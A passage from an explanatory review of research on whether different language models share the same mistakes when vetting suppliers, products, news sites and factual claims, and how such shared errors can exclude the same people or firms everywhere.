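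*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate on legal questions than the best single model, at 84.3% versus 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because one wrong option was especially plausible. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a vote could not identify which one.

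That last figure depends partly on the question format, since when many models choose from only a few options, at least one model is likely to hit on the right answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended questions using 67 models. When a set of hard science questions came with options, almost every question was answered correctly by at least one model. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, there were some that none of the 67 got right. On such open-ended tasks, the correlation between pairs of models understated how often they all failed together by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

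### Forecasts and their shared outcomes

Vetting often involves a prediction, such as whether a supplier will deliver on time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to give probabilities for 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The outcomes were already known, so the models may have read about some of them in training. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it stayed about the same when Spiro removed the 154 questions whose answers had most likely appeared in the training data. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single forecaster with some noise.

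The figure of 0.77 can't support that conclusion by itself. Spiro defines a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Almost every forecast is too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't, so errors are correlated even among forecasters who share nothing but the outcome.

Independent forecasters about as skilled as Spiro's three models could produce the same result. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters give an average of 63% to events that happen and 37% to events that don't. Each forecaster's numbers vary independently around those averages, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.77, and their average squared error is about 0.18, close to that of Spiro's models. Comparing forecasts only among events with the same outcome would be a better test.

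Spiro contrasts the 0.77 correlation with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research reported between human forecasters. The contrast is informative only if that research measured errors in the same way on similar questions. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' bias had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts. They also moved towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, little of the movement towards the models remained. For every 10 percentage points between a model's forecast and the community's earlier one, the community moved an extra 0.2 points towards the model (95% confidence interval −0.3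 to 0.7). The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it can't rule out some spread. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them, which may not be true of people vetting a supplier.

### How much would independent models agree?

Any claim that models agree too much relies on a *null model*, an assumption about how much they would agree if they were independent. Kim and colleagues assume that when a model is wrong, it is equally likely to choose any of the wrong answers. Goel and colleagues assume that a model has the same chance of being right on every question. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much such claims depend on these assumptions. Garg also co-wrote Kim and colleagues' paper.

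Differences in difficulty between questions are enough to make models err on the same ones. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard, and two models each answer 95% of the easy questions and 45% of the hard ones correctly. Within each half, their mistakes are independent. Each model is right 70% of the time overall, so a null model based only on overall accuracy predicts that both will be wrong on 9% of the questions. They are both wrong on about 15%, nearly all of them hard, and their errors have a correlation of 0.30.

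Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards using item response theory, a method from educational testing, as the null model. It predicts the chance of a right answer from the model's ability, the question's difficulty and how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. They treated each answer option as a separate item, which a model gets right by choosing the correct option or by passing over a wrong one. They then subtracted the predicted results from the actual ones and measured how strongly the remainders correlated between models. The correlations were strongly positive when the null model left out difficulty, but they shrank substantially when it was included, and some became slightly negative.

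Goel and colleagues had also checked whether difficulty explained the similarity, by grouping questions by how many models got them right. Similarity was about the same in every group and only slightly higher for the hardest questions. Jo and colleagues' null model can attribute more of the similarity to difficulty, because it fits a separate difficulty to every answer option. If most models choose the same wrong option, that option counts as difficult, whatever the reason they chose it.

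This flexibility can hide a real monoculture. Jo and colleagues had no independent measure of difficulty, so they inferred it from the models' answers. When the models were all similar, this method attributed their shared mistakes to difficult questions. In an analysis of only OpenAI's models on HELM, the correlations left after accounting for difficulty were little more than noise, as if the models were independent. Correlations among the same models appeared as they added models from other companies. The same thing happened with simpler programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

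The data alone can't show which explanation is right. Suppose every assistant misjudges the same 50 suppliers. Those suppliers may be so hard to judge that any competent evaluator would have got them wrong. Or the assistants may all rely on the same faulty trade directory, and an evaluator that phoned the suppliers' customers would have got them right. The record of right and wrong verdicts is identical in both cases. Jo and colleagues prove more generally that, for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some null model makes the evaluators independent. In the extreme case, that null model lists which evaluators will get each question right.

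Jo and colleagues recommend choosing the null model on theoretical grounds, testing a varied set of models, and looking for an explanation when reasonable null models disagree. On HELM, the models differed along a single scale that closely followed overall accuracy. Independent models would produce this pattern, but so would overly similar ones, so the result doesn't show which kind these are. On Hugging Face, the models fell into two clusters that matched neither accuracy nor subject. The clusters corresponded more closely to who had built the models and what they had built them from, and Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some monoculture on Hugging Face.

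For the brewer, this dispute matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the size of the risk. If nine assistants are all wrong about a supplier, their agreement misleads her whether the case was hard or the assistants were alike, but a differently built assistant would help her only if they were alike. Kohli's results offer a clue, with difficulty measured by how much people disagreed about a pair of sentences. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel and independent judges on the first set of questions, or 13.5% when it was divided into finer levels. Many of the panel's shared mistakes were therefore on questions that people did not find especially hard, and on those a person could give a useful second opinion.

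In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested 50 models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person, and changing the prompt changed some of an individual model's predictions. Kohli found that rewording the prompt for all nine judges left the panel's correlation almost unchanged. Both results can hold because a new prompt can change each model's answers without making the models less alike. Agreement among 50 models, some of them very small, may also differ from agreement among the few that most people use.

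Multiple-choice tests can also mislead because some models prefer certain answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that this preference was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models after overall skill. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letters rather than the content of the answers. Most of it came from one small model, and only a marginal excess remained after Ali removed the effect. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, allowed for such preferences when comparing GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 science questions. The models still shared some confident wrong answers, but the sample was too small to show that this happened more often than chance would predict. Ding notes that faulty questions could also be responsible. If an answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked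 as making the same mistake.

### Why might models err alike?

The usual explanation for shared mistakes is that developers train their models on much the same text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports a test in which models from four families described the features of 300 writing systems. The models differed in which scripts they knew well, but they misjudged the same features in the same direction and by similar amounts. The paper attributes this to the web text they had all learned from. That is plausible, but the test did not vary the training text, and the models may have had other things in common, such as similar tuning.

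Spiro's data weakly support the same conclusion. Before ChatGPT's launch, the human forecasters' biases across five subjects correlated at 0.87 with the models' biases. For example, both groups overestimated the chance of technological events by about 25 percentage points. The models may have learned these biases from what people wrote. However, five subjects are very few, and the shared outcomes are a problem here too. If unusually few predicted technologies arrived in those years, people and models would both look too optimistic about technology.

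The evidence for similar tuning is somewhat more direct. After the main training, developers usually tune a model on examples of instructions and good responses. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among tuned models than untuned ones. The CAPA between Falcon3 and Llama 3.1, which come from different developers, was 0.04 for the untuned versions and 0.17 for the tuned versions. For Falcon3 and a Mistral model, it rose from 0.02 to 0.16. Goel and colleagues suggest that the developers may have used similar instruction data, but did not test this.

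They also examined whether a different architecture makes a model err differently, using a version of Falcon built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design behind most language models. They conclude that architecture probably matters less than training data and tuning. But it may have some effect, because the tuned Mamba model had a CAPA of about 0.06 with the tuned Llama and Mistral models, well below the 0.16 to 0.17 for the transformer version of Falcon. Since they tested only one Mamba model, the difference may have other causes.

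Developers also train models on the output of other models, which is called distillation, and a model could pick up another's mistakes this way. None of these studies tests that directly. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep distillation out of their results, but a company can also train on a rival's output. Distillation might explain the near-identical errors of text-unicorn and Palmyra, but a shared base model would also explain them.

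### What is known about newer models?

Most of these measurements used models that their developers have since replaced. Spiro used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the newest models in the studies by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues date from late 2024. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the same two leaderboards, so their objection also rests largely on older models. Kohli's panel mixes models from 2024 and 2025. The models in these tests also answered without searching the web, while an assistant that vets a supplier usually searches first.

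The most recent study, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), tested something close to vetting by having 15 models judge whether claims were true. All 15 have downloadable weights, so the results are little evidence about the leading closed models. On average, two models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. That figure may be lower for a buyer, because the test paired each false claim with a true opposite and a buyer may meet a smaller share of false claims.

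Gorbett and colleagues then tested whether pairing models from different families helps. They used probes, small classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one kind of probe, pairing across families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

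The formula for joint errors shows why the benefit is so small. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, a correlation of 0.36 means that both accept 9.8% of them. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that share to 8.2%. Reducing each model's error rate to 15%, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 6.8%. A buyer who replaces an accurate second assistant with a less accurate one for the sake of variety can easily be worse off.

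Among equally accurate models, choosing ones that differ can still reduce shared mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts. Two texts with similar patterns take up less space compressed together than separately, so the saving shows how much structure they share. They removed the effects of length and character frequency, then checked how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests. Pairs whose texts shared less structure tended to share fewer wrong answers on every test. The relationship was modest (average correlation −0.22), but it held after allowing for accuracy and for the texts' similarity in meaning.

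Groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than groups of similar accuracy. They gave only slightly more right answers, so much of the improvement came from questions where no three models agreed and the group gave no answer. A panel that reaches no verdict on a supplier is still useful to the brewer if it prompts her to phone a former customer before she pays.

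## Do models agree when they judge products, sources and companies?

How much models agree depends heavily on what they are judging. Exam questions have one right answer and a short list of wrong ones, but vetting is often less clear-cut. A buyer may want the best of several similar products, or a rating for a website that few people have reviewed.

### Choosing between products

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as shopping agents in a mock online shop. The researchers showed each model a page of eight real Amazon listings from one category, such as staplers or fitness watches, in two rows of four, and told it to buy the one that would suit a typical person. They shuffled the listings between trials and counted how often the model chose each product.

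The models had different favourites. Claude chose the Fitbit Inspire watch in 45% of trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini each chose it in about 25%. This is evidence against the idea that today's models all shop alike. In some categories, however, the agents bought only a few of the eight products, and they never chose the staplers from Amazon Basics and Arrow. If buyers were spread across the three models, they would support a wider range of sellers than if they all used one, but some sellers would get no sales either way.

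Allouah and colleagues randomly varied each product's position, price, star rating, number of reviews and labels to find out what drove these choices. They then estimated how much each feature changed the odds that an agent would pick the product. The table applies their estimates to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
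|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.6% |
| Gains 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Gets the shop's "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Gets a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Each change shifts all three models' choices in the same direction, though by different amounts. The shop itself assigns the "Overall Pick" label, so careless labeling would mislead agents built on any of the three, as would inflated star ratings. A buyer who asks a second model gets different preferences, but the same labels and ratings influence both models.

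The models share a position bias toward the top row but differ in which columns they favor. If all eight products were identical, the estimates imply that Claude would choose from the top row 77% of the time, GPT-4.1 74% and Gemini 59%. Within a row, GPT-4.1 is strongly biased toward the first column, Claude toward the middle two, and Gemini toward the third and fourth. Two buyers who both used GPT-4.1 would choose the same listing about 21% of the time. If one of them switched to Claude, that would fall to about 14%, barely above the 12.5% expected from random choices. Telling the agents to ignore position did not remove the effect, and neither did giving them a plain list of product data instead of a web page.

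Most of these choices, such as which stapler to buy, have no right answer. Allouah and colleagues also ran trials that did have one, in which the listings were identical except that one had a slightly better rating. When the difference was 0.1 stars, the older GPT-4o failed to pick the better-rated listing 71.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 28.7% and GPT-4.1 roughly 15%. A second opinion is most useful when it comes from a model that is strong where the first is weak. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the better-rated listing every time, so asking it as well would have exposed all of GPT-4o's mistakes.

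During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The products had not changed, but the Fitbit Versa's share of Gemini's choices fell by 25 percentage points, and Gemini's most frequently chosen office lamp changed. The preview was slightly more likely to choose products in the bottom row, while the release was more likely to choose those in the top row. An update like this reaches all of a model's users at once. If every buyer used Gemini to choose, the Versa would lose 25 points of market share, compared with about 8 if only a third did. Claude and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change between August and September 2025.

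Sellers can also change what the agents choose. Allouah and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to rewrite one product's title in each category, using the sales figures but inventing no features. On average, the product's share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, while a few made a large one. In the mousepad test, a title based on GPT-4.1's purchases raised the product's share by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer. The same title worked much less well on the other models, raising the share by 5.3 points with Claude and 2.0 with Gemini, and the Gemini gain could be due to chance.

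Newer models seem to behave much like the older ones. A later poster on the project by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, under the same title, names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It again reports that models make different choices and that there is a risk of sales concentrating on a few sellers.

The shop experiments do not show whether agents concentrate sales more than people would, because no people took part. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) expect agents to do so, partly because models tend to reproduce average tastes, but their paper, *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, sets out a research programme and offers no new data. They also point out that agents would differ more if each knew its user's budget and tastes, which the agents in the mock shop did not.

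### Product advice in the apps that people use

Every agent in the mock shop saw the same eight listings, but when an ordinary user asks a question, the assistant decides where to look. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) took 117 product questions that people had asked chatbots and put each one three times to ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews, the generated answers in Google's search results. They ran the tests from the Netherlands in September 2026, without logging in.

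The researchers measured overlap as the number of items two answers share, divided by the number of different items across both. For example, two lists of five phones with two in common share two of eight different phones, an overlap of 25%. When the researchers repeated a question, the average overlap in recommended products was 42% for AI Overviews, 29% for Gemini and 18% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answers differed from one another about as much as they differed from AI Overviews' answers. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the method counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

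This variation spreads buyers across sellers even when all the buyers use ChatGPT, but it does not make any single answer more accurate. If five phones are equally good, recommending a different one each time does no harm. But if an assistant calls a supplier sound one day and risky the next, at least one answer is wrong, and a buyer who asks only once won't notice.

The assistants also cited different websites. For the same question, ChatGPT and Gemini shared an average of 5.4% of the sites they displayed, and in 76.7% of comparisons they had none in common. They could still have read much the same pages, because an assistant can read many pages that it does not cite. In the version of ChatGPT's technology that OpenAI sells to software developers, a search returned 37 pages on average and the answer cited about three.

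Assistants can also draw on many different sources for popular products, because the web has so many reviews of phones and headphones, while the brewer's supplier of steel fittings has only four. The audit left out highly specific questions, so it provides little evidence of how much assistants' sources would overlap when few are available.

How firmly an assistant words its advice may affect how many people follow it. When recommending products, ChatGPT stated a first-person preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of answers, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. Two assistants with equally mixed evidence could therefore leave users with different levels of confidence.

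Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also compared the apps with the versions sold to developers, which researchers often use because they are easier to test. For the same question, the two versions of ChatGPT shared only 12% of the sites they displayed, and the two versions of Gemini shared 15%. Most other evidence on how models vet things comes from the developer versions, so it may not describe what app users see.

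### Rating news sites

Models agree much more when they rate the credibility of news sites. The main evidence comes from *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023), whose revised version tests nine 2024 models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Each model received the web addresses of 7,523 news sites, without the sites' content, and either rated each site's credibility from 0 to 1 or marked it as unknown. Yang and Menczer compared the models' ratings with a combined score from six sets of expert ratings.

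All nine models rated 3,077 of the sites. On these, the average rank correlation was 0.79 between two models and 0.50 between a model and the experts. (A rank correlation is 1 when two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.) Ten of the 36 pairs of models were made by the same company, but even if those ten had agreed perfectly, the other 26 would still average about 0.71.

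This is much more agreement than the experts' ratings can explain. If two models' ratings were related only because each model partly agreed with the experts, the correlation between them would be about 0.50 × 0.50, or 0.25. After controlling for the experts' ratings, the correlation between the models is still about (0.79 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.72. Both figures are approximate because the formulas are for ordinary correlations, and these are rank correlations.

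The models therefore share something that the experts don't. The six sets of expert ratings agree closely with one another, which makes it less likely that the models have found a truth the experts missed, although experts can share mistakes too. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models summarise descriptions of each site from their training text, much of which the models probably have in common. Yang and Menczer did not test this explanation.

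Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which is aldf.org, so a majority vote would have rated the wrong organisation. Within each company's range, smaller models made more errors, while larger ones more often declined to rate a site they did not know, which at least lets the user know to look elsewhere.

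In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had six models from five developers classify 2,286 English-language news outlets as reliable or unreliable. They gave the models more information, the text of each outlet's home page, and compared the results with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites. Each model identified between 85% and 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considered unreliable. The models did worse on reliable outlets. GPT-4o mini classified 32% of these as unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%.

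Loru and colleagues also had ratings for some of the outlets from Media Bias/Fact Check, another group of expert raters. The models often matched more than 90% of its verdicts on outlets of high or low credibility, but they disagreed about those in the middle. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three quarters of these unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them more evenly. Models can look accurate here but only moderately accurate in Yang and Menczer's test partly because sorting clear cases into two groups is much easier than ranking thousands of sites, many of them in the middle, where people need more help.

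The home pages made little difference to the verdicts. Loru and colleagues repeated the test with only the web address and scored the models on F1, which is 1 when there are no missed cases or false alarms. Without the page, Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. The models seem to have relied heavily on what they had already learned about each outlet. A rating based on memory may be out of date if the outlet has since changed owners or standards, and models trained on text from the same years would then all make the same mistake.

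The models also share a political bias. In Loru and colleagues' test, the models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues think this is probably because extremist language and misinformation often appear together in the training text, so a model learns to treat one as a sign of the other. Compared with expert ratings, seven of the nine models Yang and Menczer tested were biased in the same direction. Telling a model to answer as a political independent reduced the bias. Averaging its ratings as a Democrat, an independent and a Republican worked about as well, but neither method brought the models' ratings close to the experts'.

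Agreement with experts can be misleading as well. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) found that three models' ratings of 47 American and German outlets closely matched those of Media Bias/Fact Check. But one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, sometimes named Media Bias/Fact Check in its explanations, so its training data apparently included information about the organisation's ratings. A model that has memorised the experts' ratings will match them even if it can't judge an outlet they have never rated.

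Small samples also make the match look more certain than it is. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between one model's trust in news brands and the same organisation's ratings. With only eight brands, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00.

For someone who would otherwise judge alone, experts may be the wrong comparison for a model. Loru and colleagues had 50 Italian adults without expertise and agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash assess news outlets by reading the home page and up to two articles. On the 27 outlets that both groups assessed, the adults' verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's. The agents identified every unreliable outlet but struggled with the reliable ones. An ordinary reader could make fewer mistakes by following a model, even if everyone else made the same ones.

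Models can also agree with one another more than with people when no reputation is involved. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models classify pupils' difficulties in 100 extracts from maths tutoring sessions. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when two raters always agree, was 0.76 to 0.78 between models and 0.52 to 0.60 between a model and the labels that two people had settled on after discussion. Before that discussion, the two people had agreed with each other about as well as the models matched the final labels, with a kappa of about 0.59. Anyone who looked only at the agreement between models would have overestimated their accuracy.

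### Checking claims

Tests of models as fact-checkers mostly compare each model with human fact-checkers, so they measure accuracy more than shared mistakes. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), five models assessed 61,514 claims in several languages. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73%, but gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy must refer only to the claims it judged, which means it was right on about 42% of all claims. The small Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate, at 64%, but answered much more often and was right on about 57% of all claims. A second assistant can still help if it answers claims that the first declines to judge.

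*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested fifteen models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. The models had to choose PolitiFact's rating from six labels, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire". According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, they did poorly on their own and better with curated evidence. Step-by-step reasoning and web search were not enough to make them reliable. Giving every assistant the same curated evidence would probably make them more accurate and more alike.

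*@Grok Is This True?* reports that users of the social network X asked the assistants Grok and Perplexity to check claims in English about 1.67 million times between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two assistants. On posts that human fact-checkers had also rated, Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. The correct rating is therefore in dispute for many claims, and some of the models' apparent errors may be ordinary disagreement.

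### Judging companies

None of these tests had a model judge whether a supplier was sound, so they are only indirect evidence about the brewer's question. How similar the assistants' answers would be probably depends on the kind of firm she asks about and how she words the question.

If she asks for the best of several sound suppliers, the task is like choosing a stapler. Different models will probably pick different suppliers, and where they agree, it is probably because of the ratings and labels they all read. Asking about a famous company is more like asking for a newspaper's rating. The models will probably agree, mostly correctly, about household names and notorious frauds. In less clear cases, they may still agree because they have learned the same reputation or prejudice.

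A model will have learned hardly anything about the reputation of a small maker of fittings. One model may decline to answer from memory, while a less cautious one may confuse the firm with another of a similar name, as happened with the Lyme disease foundation. When the assistants search the web, their agreement will be only as reliable as the few pages they all find.

One of those pages may be a certificate stating that the firm's fittings meet a pressure standard. An assistant can notice that a certificate has expired or covers a different factory, and it can catch a forgery by checking the certifier's public register. But if the certifier inspected the firm and wrongly passed it, the certificate is genuine and the register confirms it, so every assistant that trusts the certificate repeats the certifier's mistake.

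Suppose 10% of unsound suppliers hold a genuine certificate they did not deserve. Each of three assistants accepts 90% of these suppliers and 10% of the other unsound ones, and apart from the certificate their mistakes are independent. Each assistant then accepts 18% of unsound suppliers. If their mistakes were fully independent, all three would accept an unsound supplier 0.6% of the time. Because they all rely on the certificate, they do so 7.4% of the time.

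Better assistants would hardly reduce that figure if they still trusted the certifier. Even if each accepted only 1% of the unsound suppliers without a certificate, all three would still accept 7.3% of all unsound suppliers. To catch those, the brewer needs evidence that does not come from the certifier, such as a pressure test on a sample fitting.

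## What happens to someone every evaluator misjudges?

A sound supplier that one buyer wrongly turns down can approach another. But if every buyer consults the same evaluator, or evaluators that make the same mistake, the others will turn it down too. *Systemic exclusion* is the rejection of the same person or firm by every decision-maker it applies to. Hedden and Raghavan call it the most prominent objection to monoculture and credit the objection to the philosopher Kathleen Creel and several co-authors.

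Being rejected by everyone is arguably a different kind of harm from a single rejection. Suppose one buyer distrusts any firm with a hyphen in its web address. The rule is foolish, but those firms can sell to somebody else, and none of them has a right to that buyer's custom. If every buyer relies on an evaluator that has learned the same rule, those firms can't sell to anyone. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, argue that people need a sufficient range of opportunities, so they are harmed in this sense by losing every job or loan, but not by losing one. They add that work, credit and education let people deal with one another as equals, and that a single ranking across a whole sector can take this away from those at the bottom. They accept that some people must fail everywhere, for example when there are more applicants than jobs.

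An average error rate doesn't show whether the same people are misjudged every time. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, imagine three companies that consider the same ten excellent candidates and each wrongly reject two, an error rate of 20%. If all three reject the same two people, those two get no offers, but if no one is rejected more than once, everyone gets at least two.

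### How often do systems fail the same cases?

Bommasani and colleagues measure exclusion by dividing the share of people whom every system misjudges by the share expected if the systems erred independently. If two systems each misjudge 10% of people and their errors are independent, we would expect both to misjudge 1%. If both actually misjudge 4%, the ratio is 4.

They used this ratio to test whether systems that share training data fail the same people. They trained simple models on German credit records and US census data to make several predictions about each person, such as whether the person had a job or health insurance. In one version, all the models learned from the same people's records, and in the other, they learned from separate samples. Sharing records usually raised the ratio but left the models' error rates almost unchanged, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed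 the effect.

Sharing a base model had less consistent effects. On the task of spotting earrings and necklaces in celebrity photos, models built on a shared base had a lower ratio than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues had expected. They suggest that the base model's much broader training kept the models built on it from learning the quirks of one photo collection.

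Toups and colleagues studied commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, rather than models built for an experiment. They compared three systems on each of three tasks. On all 11 datasets, the three systems failed on the same cases more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

One of the tasks, labelling customer reviews as positive or negative, could be a step in vetting a business. On Yelp reviews, the three systems were wrong 4.3%, 11.1% and 48.6% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would misclassify the same review 0.23% of the time, but this happened for 2.1% of reviews. So when the best system was wrong, the other two were also wrong about half the time.

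Toups and colleagues deliberately left difficulty out of their null model, because what is hard for one kind of judge may be easy for another. They also argue that a person whom every system fails suffers the same consequences whether or not the case was hard. They found that difficulty could produce the pattern only if about a quarter of the cases were roughly three and a half times harder than average, which they consider extreme.

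Human judges can fail the same people too. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two models that classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using 656 images and biopsy results as the ground truth. The dermatologists' successes and failures coincided even more than the models' did. But the models failed together most often on the darkest skin, where their joint failure rate was 8.2 percentage points above the rate expected if they failed independently. On the lightest skin, it was 1.5 points below. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

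### When every firm interviews its favourites

Kim and colleagues tested exclusion in hiring by having 20 language models score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms that all advertise the same job and each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently and at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none, because the firms would all interview the same quarter.

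The 0.3% is not a sensible target because firms that choose at random ignore merit. Twenty perfect evaluators would all pick the same best quarter of applicants and also leave 75% without an interview. The 20% may therefore include both unsuitable applicants and good ones whom the models misjudged, and the simulation doesn't separate them. The simulation does suggest that a mixture of models leaves out far fewer people than a single model, even when the models' mistakes are correlated.

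### Does sharing an evaluator shut out more people?

Hedden and Raghavan argue that the result changes if we count jobs instead of interviews. A candidate whom one firm turns down can still get a job at the next, even if both use the same ranking, because the first firm's favourite is no longer available. If two firms each hire one of three candidates and all rankings are equally likely, each candidate has a one in three chance of ending up without a job, whether the firms share a ranking or use separate ones. As in Peng and Garg's model, monoculture changes who goes without work but not how many people do.

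In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, 30 firms with one job each hired from 60 applicants, so here too the number of people left without work, 30, didn't depend on which models the firms used. The successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all the firms shared a model, as the theory predicts.

Critics also fear that one biased evaluator could shut out a whole social group. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, a shared ranking leaves everyone in a group of ten jobless only if it puts all ten at the bottom. Hedden and Raghavan point out that under polyculture, the group could be shut out without being at the bottom of all 90 rankings, because someone whom every firm ranks second will miss out if each firm's favourite is a different person.

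Whether monoculture or polyculture is worse for a group therefore depends on how biased the available evaluators are. If each evaluator puts some group last, monoculture is certain to shut out a group, while polyculture may not. If none is that biased, monoculture can't shut out a whole group, but polyculture still could through an unlucky combination of rankings.

### Vetting usually has a pass mark

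This reply works because the number of jobs is fixed, but vetting rarely has a fixed number of places. When the brewer asks whether a supplier is sound, approving one doesn't take a place from another. Likewise, any number of newspapers can be reliable at once. Hedden and Raghavan grant that polyculture accepts more people when every decision-maker applies a fixed pass mark. They set this case aside for hiring because it would mean that polyculture creates jobs. They also grant that monoculture would probably exclude more people where several judges can reward the same person, as with film awards, which vetting resembles more than it does hiring.

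Suppose 1,000 sound suppliers each approach the same ten buyers, and each supplier needs at least five of them to stay in business. Suppose also that an evaluator wrongly rejects a sound supplier 10% of the time. On average, 1,000 of the 10,000 approaches end in a wrongful rejection, whether or not the buyers share an evaluator. With ten independent evaluators, about one supplier in 6,800 fails. With one shared evaluator, about one in ten loses all ten buyers and fails.

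Hedden and Raghavan's point still applies to total sales. The buyers need fittings whatever mistakes the evaluator makes, so an excluded firm's orders go to its competitors. But one supplier can fill many orders, so more suppliers can end up with no customers even if total sales stay the same. When an assistant wrongly calls a person dishonest, there is no such offsetting gain, because nobody else acquires the reputation that person loses.

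Vetting is supposed to exclude suppliers who deserve rejection. Polyculture, the use of different models by different evaluators, gives extra chances to dishonest suppliers as well as to those wrongly rejected.

Hedden and Raghavan make two further arguments that could apply to vetting. One is that competition can push evaluators to differ. If every film award went to the same actor, people would watch only the first ceremony, so the later ones would have a reason to choose differently. This pressure is probably weaker in vetting, because the brewer wants an assistant that is right about a supplier, not one that is original.

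The other argument is that discrimination by a single evaluator may be easier to find and fix. Outcomes under monoculture follow directly from one ranking, while those under polyculture depend on many rankings and on which firm chose first. An auditor could test one shared model on thousands of suppliers, and a correction would reach every buyer at once. This is an advantage, especially when the bias is against a group, but it helps less when the victims have nothing obvious in common. In Bommasani and colleagues' census experiment, the models failed the same individuals more often than chance predicts, but a comparison of racial groups showed hardly any excess, so an audit by race would have missed most of the problem.

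### Wolf River Electric and Google

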